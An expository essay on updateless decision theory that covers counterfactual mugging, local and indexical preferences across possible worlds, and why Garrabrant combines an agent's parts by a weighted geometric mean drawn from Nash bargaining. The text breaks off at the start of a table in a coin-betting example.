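# Aggregating preferences across possible worlds in updateless decision theory

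## What does an updateless agent choose?

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose among its available actions. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is one proposal within it. An agent that follows UDT works out which rule for acting looked best before it learned anything and keeps to that rule, rather than working out at each moment what would be best given everything it has learned. Wei Dai first described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August of that year, and the name came later.

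An updateless agent plans for many possible worlds at once. If some of its preferences concern only the world it turns out to live in, a plan that is good across all the worlds together may be very bad for a preference tied to one of them. Scott Garrabrant proposed a way of combining such preferences, and Abram Demski later adapted it in *Geometric UDT*.

### Worlds, policies and the prior

In this literature, a world is one complete way things might be. Demski describes it as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to every proposition. A utility function assigns each world a number, higher for worlds the agent likes better. The prior is the probability the agent gives each world before it observes anything. To get a plan's expected utility, the agent multiplies the plan's utility in each world by that world's probability and adds up the results. If there are two equally likely worlds,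 a plan with a utility of 10 in one and 4 in the other has an expected utility of 7.

An observation is anything the agent takes in, and a policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what the agent does after each possible observation. "Carry an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. With two possible forecasts and two possible actions, there are four policies, including bad ones such as carrying the umbrella only when the forecast is dry.

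An updateful agent waits for its observation, strikes out every world the observation excludes, rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again sum to 1 (this is Bayesian updating), and picks the best action by the new probabilities. An updateless agent does its sums by the prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the procedure down compactly. For every possible map f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

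EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the ways everything might go, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It finds the map f* with the highest total. Then, on receiving input X, it returns f*(X). The calculation does not depend on X at all, and the agent needs to do it only once.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, as an example from Wei Dai shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The agent chooses the policy, from histories of draws to predictions, with the best average score over every order in which the balls might come out. The policy's prediction after a first red ball affects the score only in orders that begin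 with red, and the second ball is red in four ninths of those. The best prediction is therefore 4/9, the same as an updating agent would give.

An updateless agent usually acts just as an updateful one does, because what a policy prescribes for an observation usually matters only in the worlds where the agent makes that observation. All the other worlds contribute the same amount whichever action the policy prescribes, so they don't affect the comparison. The two agents can choose differently when something in one world depends on what the agent would do in another.

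### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being who reliably predicts people's choices and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100. Nesov stipulates that you will never meet Omega again, so you gain nothing from a good reputation.

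There are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Tails (probability ½) | Heads (probability ½) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateful agent has seen tails, so it now assigns heads probability zero. It compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. The updateless agent compares the policies using the last column, where paying is better by $4,950, so it pays.

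This can hold even if Omega sometimes guesses wrong. Suppose it guesses the agent's policy correctly with probability q. The expected gain is 5,000q − 50 dollars from paying and 5,000(1 − q) dollars from refusing. At these stakes, paying is therefore better whenever q is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Most people are drawn to both answers. Nesov says that giving up the money seems absurd once the coin has landed, and he asks whether a choice with "only counterfactual benefit" can count as winning. Yet almost anyone would agree to the deal before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* uses this point against the two best-known rival theories, causal decision theory (which ranks acts by what they bring about) and evidential decision theory (which ranks them by what they are evidence for). Agents following either theory refuse Omega when the request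 comes, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Such an agent has a reason to commit itself in advance. Nesov imagines a contract under which it forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses, so that paying Omega $100 would be cheaper even after tails. But in his story the agent hears of the game only after the toss, when it is too late to sign a contract. An updateless agent pays anyway, as if it had signed one.

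Some people find this conclusion easier to accept when it is described differently. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats paying as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory proper, and reaches the same recommendations.

The discussion under Nesov's post contains a stronger objection. A second being, "No-mega", might give $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega, so why should an agent prepare for Omega and not for No-mega? An updateless agent uses its prior to decide. Let n be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − n that of meeting Omega. In expectation, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − n) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000n, so the agent should pay only if n is below about 0.33. The objection doesn't refute the updateless answer, but it shows how much that answer depends on the prior.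 Two updateless agents with different priors can respond to the same request in opposite ways without either miscalculating.

### Preferences over whole collections of worlds

The agent that pays knows that the coin landed tails, but its calculation still weights the heads world by one half. This raises the question of what that half now measures.

Wei Dai's original formulation starts from preferences and brings in probabilities over worlds only as a special case. It represents each world as a computer program, P1, P2, P3 and so on, which may contain the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. Running these programs produces execution histories E1, E2, E3 and so on. The agent's utility function assigns a single number to the whole list ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how likely each list would be if it gave Y, and it picks the output with the highest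 expected utility.

Now suppose that what the agent wants in one world never depends on what happens in another. Wei Dai observes that its preferences then take a simpler form, a probability for each world together with a utility function for each world's history:

U(E1, E2, …) = p1·u1(E1) + p2·u2(E2) + …

This is the familiar probability-weighted sum. Counterfactual mugging has this form, with p1 = p2 = ½ and utility measured in dollars. In Wei Dai's coding of the problem, the agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends with nothing in one world and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both. Paying is therefore better by $4,950 on average, which matches Nesov's figure.

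Many intelligible preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum of per-world utilities. For example, an agent might want a certain poem to survive in at least one of two worlds and not mind which. Saving the poem in world 1 then matters only if it is lost in world 2. A weighted sum would give saving it in world 1 the same value either way, so no choice of probabilities and per-world utilities can reproduce this preference. The general formulation can represent it because it allows any function of the whole list of outcomes.

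Two easily confused kinds of probability are involved here. The numbers p1, p2 and so on are attached to worlds. The agent is also uncertain about what its output leads to, since it cannot trace every consequence of every program. Wei Dai applies expected utility to this second uncertainty in all cases, though he calls even that a temporary placeholder until someone solves the problem of mathematical uncertainty. So the founding document of updateless decision theory does not require an agent to add up its interests across worlds, though the agent does so if its preferences happen to be independent from world to world.

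The 2009 version had the agent choose an output only for the input it had actually received. McAllister's version, which cites a later correction by Wei Dai, has it choose the whole map from inputs to outputs. This matters when different worlds require different outputs. Suppose an agent sees "1" in one world and "2" in the other, and succeeds only if its two outputs differ. If it chooses each output separately, it has to guess the other one to know which is right. Choosing the map settles both together. Any scheme for dividing work and leisure among worlds also requires choosing the whole map, because what is right in one world depends on what the map prescribes in the others.

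### Probabilities as degrees of caring

In the weighted sum, each world's probability appears only as a multiplier of its utility. Suppose the heads world has a probability of ¼ instead of ½, but the agent values a dollar there three times as much as a dollar in the tails world. The sum for paying is then ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 3 × 10,000 = 7,425, one and a half times the old figure, and the sum for refusing is still zero. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so an observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether it thought heads was likely or cared a lot about what happens there.

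Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four readings of these numbers. On the first, one world is real and probabilities express beliefs about which. On the second, all possible worlds are real and probabilities express beliefs about which one the agent is in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others. On the fourth, all worlds are real and the probability of a world is how much the agent cares about it. Dai thinks every reading suffers from arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to reflect total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information, and it is hard to say where that information came from. He leans towards the fourth reading because arbitrariness is least of a problem there, since people may care about what they like. This reading also suits an updateless agent. The agent that pays Omega knows how the coin landed, but the half it assigns to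 heads still makes sense as a measure of how much it cares about the heads world.

This view may permit too much. A reader of the post asked why, if the numbers only represent how much an agent cares about each world, the agent shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well and stop making an effort. The reply in the thread was that people don't care that way. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds exist would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets. This seems right as a description of people's psychology, but it gives no reason why anyone ought to care in one pattern rather than another.

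David Matolcsi argues in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) that neither formal priors nor betting odds define probability satisfactorily. He accepts the caring reading and shows how much patterns of caring can differ. Garrabrant had suggested caring about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their mathematical laws. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi replies that ranking worlds by how dramatic they are seems about as compelling to him, and he puts only around 0.1% of his concern on simplicity as such. He still acts much as other people do, because he thinks he has little influence over the dramatic worlds and a good deal over the simple ones. He says his figures are guesses, but they illustrate how an agent on this reading can still use evidence to learn where its actions make a difference, though not to determine what to care about.

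### An agent made of parts

If the probability of a world measures how much an agent cares about it, there is no obvious reason for the agent to use the same probability for everything it wants. A person may want disease cured in every world where people can fall ill, but want a free evening only in the world they are actually in. Applying a single probability p1 for world 1 to both wishes hides this difference.

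One way to keep such wishes separate is to treat the agent as a set of parts, each of which is a single preference regarded as a party with its own utility function. Each part has a weight, its share of influence over the policy, and the weights sum to 1. An agent might have a part with weight 2/3 that wants useful work done and a part with weight 1/3 that wants to play games. The weights determine how much each preference counts and are separate from the prior, which determines how much each world counts. The parts are a bookkeeping device, and whether they are useful is open to dispute. Matolcsi at first treated his own concerns as members of a parliament who negotiate and bet with one another, but he dropped this approach because he could find no case in which it improved on a plain weighted sum. Demski does have parties bargain, and he chooses the policy by multiplying their gains, a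 method related to the weighted geometric mean that Garrabrant favours.

These approaches disagree even in a case with only two worlds. Suppose the worlds are equally likely, and an hour of work does five times as much good in the first as in the second. The agent must fix one policy before it knows which world it is in, and it could choose to work all day in the first world and play all day in the second. A part of the agent that wants work done, no matter where, favors this plan because each hour of work goes where it does the most good. A part that wants games played, no matter where, gets half of all the hours. But a part that wants to play in this world, whichever world this is, gets nothing in the first world, and the hours of play in the second don't compensate it. Wei Dai's utility function over whole lists of histories can favor the plan or rule it out, depending on how the function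 is built, and his formulation leaves open how to build it out of parts that care about different worlds.

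## Which preferences are local to one world?

A wish to play "in this world, whichever world this is" has to take a more exact form before it can have a share in choosing a policy. Number the worlds 1 to n. Let π be a policy, and let oᵢ(π) be everything that happens in world i if the agent follows π. A preference is local to world i if a utility function of that world's outcome alone can represent it:

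U(π) = v(oᵢ(π)).

Two policies with the same outcome in world i then have the same utility, however much they differ elsewhere. A preference is nonlocal if it needs a function of the whole policy,

U(π) = V(o₁(π), o₂(π), …, oₙ(π)),

in which at least two worlds make a difference.

Suppose there are two worlds, with g₁ hours of play in world 1 and g₂ in world 2. A preference for play in either world has the utility function g₁ + g₂, which increases if four hours in world 1 are given up to get five in world 2. A preference local to world 1 has the utility function g₁. That trade lowers it, as does any loss of play in world 1, however many hours world 2 gains.

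A preference that is local to one world can still give the agent a reason to care about what it does in another. In counterfactual mugging, a part of the agent that wants money only in the heads world prefers paying to refusing by $10,000, because Omega's gift in that world depends on the agent paying in the tails world. A part that wants money only in the tails world prefers refusing to paying by $100. Both preferences are local because the definition concerns only what a part wants, not what brings it about. An agent that adds up dollars over both worlds has a nonlocal preference.

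### Selfishness, indexicals and diminishing returns

Locality is easy to confuse with selfishness, indexicality and diminishing returns. A selfish preference is for the holder's own welfare. An indexical preference is about something that depends on who holds it, where and when, as in "me, here, now". Under a preference with diminishing returns, each further unit of something is worth less than the one before. Each preference below has exactly one of these properties.

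| Preference | Local | Selfish | Indexical | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as possible of the trapped miners in world 3 get out, each counting equally | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ada's wish that Ada, picked out by a full description, has the most pleasure in total over all worlds | No | Yes | No | No |
| The people who live near me eat well, with every meal in every world counting equally | No | No | Yes | No |
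| All worlds have trees, with each further tree in a world counting for less | No | No | No | Yes |

The wish for an evening of games may well have all four properties, so it is hard to tell which one explains a given choice.

A local preference can be expressed with the indexical phrase "this world", which, unlike "World 3", refers to a different world for each of the agent's counterparts. If the agent has a counterpart in each of five worlds, and each wishes to play "in this world", they have five preferences, each local to one world. Other indexicals, such as "I", can distinguish between people within a world. If two copies of a person live in the same world, "I should get the cake" means something different for each copy. A preference local to that world gives the outcome a single number, so it can't match both copies' preferences.

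### Garrabrant's argument

In *Respecting Your Local Preferences* (2022), Garrabrant imagines a person whose world-saving part has weight 2/3 and whose game-playing part has weight 1/3. The world-saving part proposes to work in high-leverage worlds, where a unit of effort does a lot of good, and to play in the others. Garrabrant thinks this proposal misdescribes the wish to play, although it seems to benefit both parts, since the person saves more worlds and plays more games.

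His argument starts from introspection. He finds that the part of him that wants to play doesn't much care about other Everett branches (the branches into which reality splits on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics). It wants to play in this world, and he doesn't consider that a mistake. But he sees no reason why his altruistic side should care about this branch more than any other.

He then imagines going back to before he had observed which world he was in, and offering the same part a choice between more total play concentrated in a few futures and less total play spread equally over all of them. The part chooses the equal spread.

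He concludes that the game-playing part, before the observation, is a coalition of many versions of him who all want to play but won't trade arbitrary amounts of one version's play for another's. Giving the coalition one utility function that adds up its hours of play is therefore a mistake. The agent should have a separate game-playing part for each world and divide the original weight among them, so that with five worlds each part gets 1/15.

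### Does the preference for an equal spread show locality?

Someone who treated all the play as one good with diminishing returns could also prefer the equal spread. Suppose three futures are equally likely. One plan gives two hours of play in each, and the other gives nine hours in one future and none in the rest. A part that counts total hours prefers the concentrated plan, by 9 to 6. A part that adds up the square roots of the hours prefers the equal plan, as Garrabrant's player does, because the equal plan scores 3 × √2 ≈ 4.24 and the concentrated plan scores √9 = 3. But this second part is still a single nonlocal part that trades freely between worlds.

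Raising the offer doesn't always separate the two explanations. The square-root part accepts the concentrated plan once the one lucky future gets more than 18 hours, whereas Garrabrant's coalition is supposed to have members whom no amount of play elsewhere can compensate. But a nonlocal part can also refuse every such offer if its diminishing returns have a ceiling. For example, if h hours in a future are worth h/(h + 1), the equal plan scores 3 × 2/3 = 2, and the concentrated plan scores less than 1 however many hours it offers.

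Spreading the gain over many futures is more revealing. Suppose one future loses its two hours so that every other future gets 2.1 hours instead of two. By the same formula, the loss is 2/3 and the gain in each other future is 1/93, so the nonlocal part favors the trade when more than 62 other futures gain. A wish that still counts against the trade when a million other futures gain looks much more like a set of separate claims.

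Even this test isn't conclusive. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a part that adds up the logarithms of the hours will never accept a future with no play. Yet its choices can be the same as those of a coalition of local parts. Suppose there are g₁ and g₂ hours of play in two worlds, and the agent combines its parts by a weighted geometric mean, multiplying their utilities after raising each to the power of its weight. One nonlocal part with weight 1/3 and utility √(g₁g₂), which ranks plans just as the sum of logarithms does, contributes (g₁g₂)^(1/6) to the product. Two local parts with utilities g₁ and g₂ and weight 1/6 each contribute g₁^(1/6) × g₂^(1/6), which is the same quantity, so the agent will choose the same policy in both cases.

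Locality by itself doesn't lead to a preference for the equal spread either. The part local to world 1 would put all the play in world 1. The choice made by a coalition of such parts depends on how its members settle their differences. If each member didn't know which of the three futures was its own and maximised its expected hours, all of them would choose the concentrated plan, which averages three hours, over the equal spread, which averages two.

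Most of the case for splitting the wish by world rests on the introspective claim that play in other worlds does nothing to satisfy it. The preference for an equal spread shows only that total hours is the wrong utility function for the wish. Garrabrant presents the introspective claim as a report about himself and a guess about his readers, and readers may differ. If someone takes a little comfort in the thought of their other selves playing, their wish is only mostly local. Whether the wish is local matters even when it doesn't change the chosen policy. On the coalition reading, a world without play contains a part that has lost everything it cares about, while on the other reading a single part has made a trade and may be better off.

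### Wei Dai on indexical values

The wish to play in this world is indexical as well as local. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai puts indexical values first on a list of open problems for updateless decision theory and says they "are not reflectively consistent". An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not change its values or its way of deciding if given the chance.

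He illustrates the problem in the discussion under an earlier essay, *Where do selfish values come from?*. Someone is about to make a copy of you. One of the two people will then choose between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two units for the other. Suppose you are an egoist who cares only about the pleasure you will feel. Before the copying, you have an even chance of being the chooser. The selfish option is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 to you and the generous one ½ × 2 = 1, so you want the chooser to be generous. But the chooser is also an egoist and will take the one unit. You would therefore rather turn yourself into a different kind of agent before the copying.

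According to Dai, updateless theory avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent has no indexical values. This assumption is built into what the utility function takes as its input. In the 2009 formulation, the input is a list of the histories of all the worlds, and nothing in the list marks one history, or one person within a history, as the agent's own. The function can value some people more than others, but only by a rule that stays the same whatever the agent observes. Dai puts "solves" in quotation marks when he describes this, because people do seem to have indexical values and the theory doesn't cover what they should do about them.

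The earlier essay describes three designs for a selfish agent. The first has a utility function defined over its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. The second starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and Dai counts both as reflectively inconsistent. The third has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent itself. It is consistent, but Dai thinks people can't start out this way, since nobody is born with such a description in their brain.

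A reader replied that people may not need a description, because a brain can point to the person it belongs to. Similarly, a stored file address finds the right data on its original computer but something else on another machine. "This world" works in roughly the same way. The agent's counterparts can have identical wishes, and each wish will refer to a different world.

Dai expects an AI whose concern narrows with each observation to repair itself by freezing its current values. A person might instead think the narrowing was a mistake and try to undo it, and someone who returned to their values from before their first observation would no longer be selfish. In the games, freezing after observing world 2 would leave a preference local to world 2, while undoing the narrowing would restore a concern with play in every world.

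Another option for an updateless agent is Garrabrant's coalition, which replaces the shifting wish to play "here" with a fixed set of parts, one for each world, each with a utility function of the type the theory allows. This deals only with indexicals that pick out worlds, so two copies in one world would need a further split by person. The agent also still needs weights for the parts and a rule for combining them.

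### Is the inconsistency due to indexical values or to updating?

A commenter on Dai's list replied that nonindexical values aren't reflectively consistent either if the agent is updateful. Counterfactual mugging supports this. Suppose an agent cares only about the number of trees, wherever they grow and whoever plants them. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent to fell 100 trees. On heads, it plants 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have agreed on tails. Before the toss, the agent wants to be the kind that agrees, because that gains 4,950 trees on average. After updating on tails, it refuses, even though its values haven't changed and don't refer to the agent itself. LessWrong describes the same reversal in causal and evidential decision theory.

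The reply shows that updating is enough to cause inconsistency, but Dai's point still holds. In the copying case, an agent that wanted the most pleasure for anyone would favour the generous option both before and after the copying, even if it updated. The egoist's preference changes because "me" comes to refer to someone else. An updateless egoist would keep to the generous policy, but it would then serve both copies alike, which isn't what the chooser means by looking after itself. So updatelessness makes nonindexical values consistent, but it has to change indexical values to make them consistent.

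Another commenter compared indexical values with hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off but switch to the smaller one when it is close. Indexical values make copies of a person who exist side by side disagree, much as hyperbolic discounting makes a person's earlier and later selves disagree. The commenter accepts that people may be like this but thinks rational agents should negotiate internally until they act as one coherent agent. They could do this as a coalition of local parts that bargain over a policy.

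Some philosophers deny that anything needs repair when a later self reverses an earlier self's preference. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which a person at different times is not in principle a single decision-maker, so the reversal needn't be irrational. The two selves still conflict, however, since the egoist who is about to be copied has a reason to bind the chooser if it can.

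### Nosy neighbours

Demski approaches locality differently, by considering an agent that is unsure what it should value. Each candidate answer is a value hypothesis with its own utility function, and it is true in some worlds and false in others. In *Geometric UDT* he calls a hypothesis a nosy neighbour if its utility function also depends on what happens in worlds where the hypothesis is false. He credits the discovery and the name to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. He calls hypotheses "nice neighbors" if their utility functions depend only on worlds where they are true, though a reader objected that such a neighbour doesn't mind if everyone around it is being tortured.

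Suppose an agent doesn't know whether eating meat is wrong and expects to find out. The hypothesis that it is wrong can be nice or nosy. Under the nice version, eating meat is bad only in worlds where it really is wrong, while under the nosy version it is bad everywhere, including worlds where the agent learns that meat is fine. Many people who object to cruelty have nosy preferences, since they would want it stopped even in a world where the correct values permitted it. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so he doesn't rule such hypotheses out. Nosy hypotheses can change what an updateless agent does, as in his example of an agent choosing between puppies and rainbows.

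A nosy hypothesis has a nonlocal preference. A nice hypothesis may be true in many worlds, and its preference may allow a loss in one of them in exchange for a gain in another. So its preference is local to the set of worlds where it is true, but not necessarily to a single world.

It is not obvious how a hypothesis could be nosy. Demski's utility function scores each world separately, based on which propositions are true there. It first checks which values are correct in that world and then scores the world by them. A hypothesis therefore seems to affect only the scores of worlds where it is true.

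Demski argues that some propositions inside one world, which he calls "windows to other worlds", concern what happens in another. A world might contain a fact about what the agent would have done if different values had been correct, and a utility function can take that fact into account like any other. The other world doesn't have to exist, since someone may work out in detail what would have happened there or run a simulation of it. Mathematics alone may be enough, because it contains specifications of both worlds, or of close approximations to them. Demski gives the example of the Game of Life, a simple set of rules for how patterns of cells develop on a grid. An agent that cares about what happens in the Game of Life as an abstract object, and not only in copies running on nearby computers, already has nosy values.

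If the outcome oᵢ(π) includes every proposition true in world i, and some of these are about world j, a function of oᵢ(π) alone can respond to events in world j for their own sake. The definition of a strictly local preference must therefore also require the preference to ignore such propositions except as evidence about world i.

In a footnote, Demski adds that beliefs can have the same effect as nosy values. Omega might simulate another world and create or destroy puppies in this one according to what it finds. An agent that cares only about puppies in this world would then have a stake in what it does in the other, just as the part that wants money in the heads world has a stake in paying on tails. If Omega stopped simulating, only an agent with nosy values would still care about the other world.

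Demski returns to the size of these sets of worlds in a later essay, *Coherent Care*. He suggests dividing the worlds into groups according to what the agent might turn out to care about. The agent's policy must then be one that can't be improved for one group without making it worse for another. If all worlds form a single group, the result is ordinary updateless decision theory, which pays in counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails form separate groups, paying is better for heads and refusing is better for tails, so the requirement permits the agent to refuse. The agent can justify refusing on the ground that it wants its utility in the real world and hadn't known which world that was. Demski suggests that fully updateful behaviour becomes correct if the groups are fine enough. He adds that he hasn't completely worked out the picture and isn't certain of the details.

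## Why multiply utilities instead of adding them?

Dividing a wish by world gives an updateless agent more parts, but the agent still needs a way to choose a policy when its parts want different things. The familiar method is to multiply each part's utility by its weight and add up the results. Garrabrant prefers the weighted geometric mean. If there are k parts with utilities u₁, …, uₖ and weights w₁, …, wₖ, the agent picks the policy π with the largest value of

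G(π) = u₁(π)^w₁ × u₂(π)^w₂ × … × uₖ(π)^wₖ.

No utility may be negative.

The two methods can disagree about simple choices. Suppose a part with weight 2/3 wants problems solved and a part with weight 1/3 wants hours of play. Plan A yields 8 solved problems and 1 hour of play, and plan B yields 5 solved problems and 4 hours of play. The weighted sum is about 5.7 for A and 4.7 for B, so an agent that adds picks A. The weighted geometric mean is 8^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) = 4 for A and 5^(2/3) × 4^(1/3) ≈ 4.64 for B, so an agent that multiplies picks B.

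Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln G = w₁ ln u₁ + w₂ ln u₂ + … + wₖ ln uₖ.

ln G rises whenever G does, so the same policy maximises both, but ln G makes it easier to see how the agent trades one part's interests against another's. A small change in u₁ changes ln G by about w₁ times the proportional change in u₁. Doubling the hours of play therefore has the same value whether they go from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20, and in the example it makes up for a fall of up to 29% in the number of problems solved. If any part gets zero, G is zero, so the agent will never leave a part with nothing when some other policy gives every part something.

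Garrabrant (2022) uses "geometric rationality", the title of his series of posts, to name techniques that tend to maximise a geometric mean of "natural features" of the world or the self. He finds the geometric mean easier to interpret than the logarithm, because a geometric mean of sums of money is itself a sum of money, while it is hard to say what the logarithm of a dollar is.

### Nash's conditions

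The product comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and asked how much each should expect to gain. He used utility functions to represent each person's preferences among lotteries. If u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, so the preferences fix neither the zero nor the unit of utility. Nash sets each person's zero at the outcome without cooperation and leaves the unit free. He then plots each possible agreement as a point, with one person's utility on each axis. The two people can also agree to a lottery between any two agreements, so the set of points contains the line segment between any two of its points.

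Nash places conditions on the point they should settle on.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No mutual improvement | They never settle on an agreement when another is better for both | Always staying without a deal |
| Symmetry | If the two positions are interchangeable, both people get the same utility | Giving the first person as much as possible |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If they would pick an agreement from a larger set, they also pick it from a smaller set that contains it | Giving each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained |
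| Freedom of units | A change in the unit of one person's utility leaves the agreement as it was | Maximising the sum of the utilities |

Nash did not number the last condition, because it follows from how he defines utility. Later lists include it as a separate condition, as in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of how agents in distant parts of the universe might compromise. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains.

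To prove this, we choose units so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have a sum above 2, because moving a little way from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. All the available points therefore fit inside a square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side along the line where the sum is 2. If every point in that square were available, symmetry and the ban on mutual improvement would select (1, 1). By the condition on irrelevant alternatives, removing the unavailable points doesn't change this choice. Restoring the original units doesn't change it either.

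In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, together worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. He receives a pen, a toy and a knife, together worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. No deal has a total above 18, but several reach it. In one of them, Bill gives up only the book for the same three items, so he gains 18 and Jack gains nothing. An arbitrator who looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer 14 and 4 to 18 and 0.

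Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, in which each person gets the same fraction of the largest gain open to them. Suppose two people can divide 10 units of utility in any way they like. Both this rule and Nash's give them 5 each. If a law then forbids any deal that gives the second person more than 5, Nash's answer stays the same, since the equal division is still legal. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the first person now gets 6.67 and the second 3.33, because the second person's largest possible gain has halved. Choosing between the rules depends on whether someone's claim should weaken when they lose the chance of a deal that nobody was going to make.

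Treutlein sides with Nash, partly because of how his rule treats parties that share an interest. Suppose two of three parties have the same utility function, and one unit of utility can go either to the pair or to the third party. The rival rule gives the pair half, as if they were one party, while Nash's product gives them two thirds. The number of parties therefore matters for an agent that divides its wishes into many parts. In Garrabrant's coalition, splitting a part doesn't increase its influence, because the new parts share the old part's weight. Two parts with the same utility u and weight 1/6 each together contribute u^(1/6) × u^(1/6) = u^(1/3), the same as one part with weight 1/3.

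Unequal weights require giving up symmetry. Treutlein reports that the rules that meet the other conditions are those that raise each gain to some positive power, with the powers summing to 1, and maximise the product. These powers are the weights, and the conditions don't restrict them further. In the simplest cases, a part's weight is its share of what there is to divide. Suppose an agent with weights of 2/3 for work and 1/3 for play has a 12-hour day, and each part's utility is its number of hours. The weighted geometric mean is largest with 8 hours of work and 4 of play, while the weighted sum is largest with 12 hours of work.

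### Units and zero points

The sum's dependence on units is easy to see with plans A and B. Suppose the agent starts to measure play in minutes.

| Method | Play in hours | Play in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A: (2×8 + 1)/3 ≈ 5.7; B: (2×5 + 4)/3 ≈ 4.7 | A: (2×8 + 60)/3 ≈ 25.3; B: (2×5 + 240)/3 ≈ 83.3 |
| Weighted geometric mean | A: 4; B: 4.64 | A: 4 × 60^(1/3) ≈ 15.7; B: 4.64 × 60^(1/3) ≈ 18.2 |

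Changing the unit alone makes the agent that adds utilities switch from A to B. The agent that multiplies them still prefers B, because both products grow by the same factor. Bill would fare badly under a sum if all of Jack's utilities were written ten times larger. The highest total would then require Bill to hand over everything he owns and get back at most the pen, which would leave him worse off than with no deal.

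A defender of sums can reply that the units were badly chosen. One proposal is to scale the utility functions so that they all have equal variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives a case where this still leaves one party worse off. Two parties face four outcomes with utilities (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). The two parties' utilities already have equal variance, so they need no rescaling. The total is highest at (−1, 3), where the first party does worse than at (0, 0), the outcome they would have reached if each had looked after itself.

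With the right choice of units, a sum agrees with the product. If we measure Bill's gains in units of 12 and Jack's in units of 5, Nash's deal scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the deal in which Bill keeps the ball scores about 1.97. Garrabrant proves a general version for agents that can randomise. If we choose units so that every part gets exactly 1 under the policy with the highest geometric mean, that policy also has the highest weighted sum, and no other policy gives the worst-off part more than 1. So an agent that multiplies behaves like one that adds, with exchange rates that depend on its options. Because these rates can change with the options, the agent can violate the independence axiom, which it would satisfy if the rates were fixed.

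Multiplying utilities gives the same result whatever units each party uses. This is a strong argument for multiplying when the parties have no common measure, as with two strangers, but a weaker one when they are parts of one person. Someone deciding how to spend an evening may know that they would give up an hour of games to finish a certain job, and a method that ignores units discards this knowledge. In the example of the 12-hour day, the part that wants to play gets its 4 hours whether the person loves games or only mildly enjoys them. The strength of a wish affects the result only if the agent builds it into the weights.

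Multiplying also requires a zero point, which adding does not. If the agent adds 10 to the utility of play under both plans, both weighted sums rise equally, but the geometric means become 8.9 for A and 7.0 for B, which reverses the choice. Before multiplying, the agent also has to discard any policy that gives a part negative utility, because utilities of −2 and −3 have a product of 6, which is larger than the product of 1 and 5. Hours and dollars have an obvious zero, and Garrabrant defines his techniques for features of that kind. A wish to avoid pain has no obvious zero, so the agent would need some other way to set its disagreement point.

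### Betting for potential selves

Garrabrant thinks there is a reason to multiply even when the parties share a common unit, and illustrates it with a bet. You have $100 and are about to toss a coin that you believe has a 60% chance of landing heads. Someone offers you even odds on either side, for any bet up to $100. Before you look, you might turn out to be either of two people, one who sees heads and one who sees tails. Garrabrant treats both as stakeholders in the decision, with shares of 60% and 40%.

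Let x be the number of dollars you stake on heads. Your expected wealth is

0.6(100 + x) + 0.4(100 − x) = 100 + 0.2x,

which keeps rising until x = 100. To maximise the geometric mean, (100 + x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4, you set the two proportional effects equal:

0.6/(100 + x) = 0.4/(100 − x), so x = 20.

| Method | Stake on heads | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Expected wealth | Geometric mean |
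|---|---|---|---|---|---|
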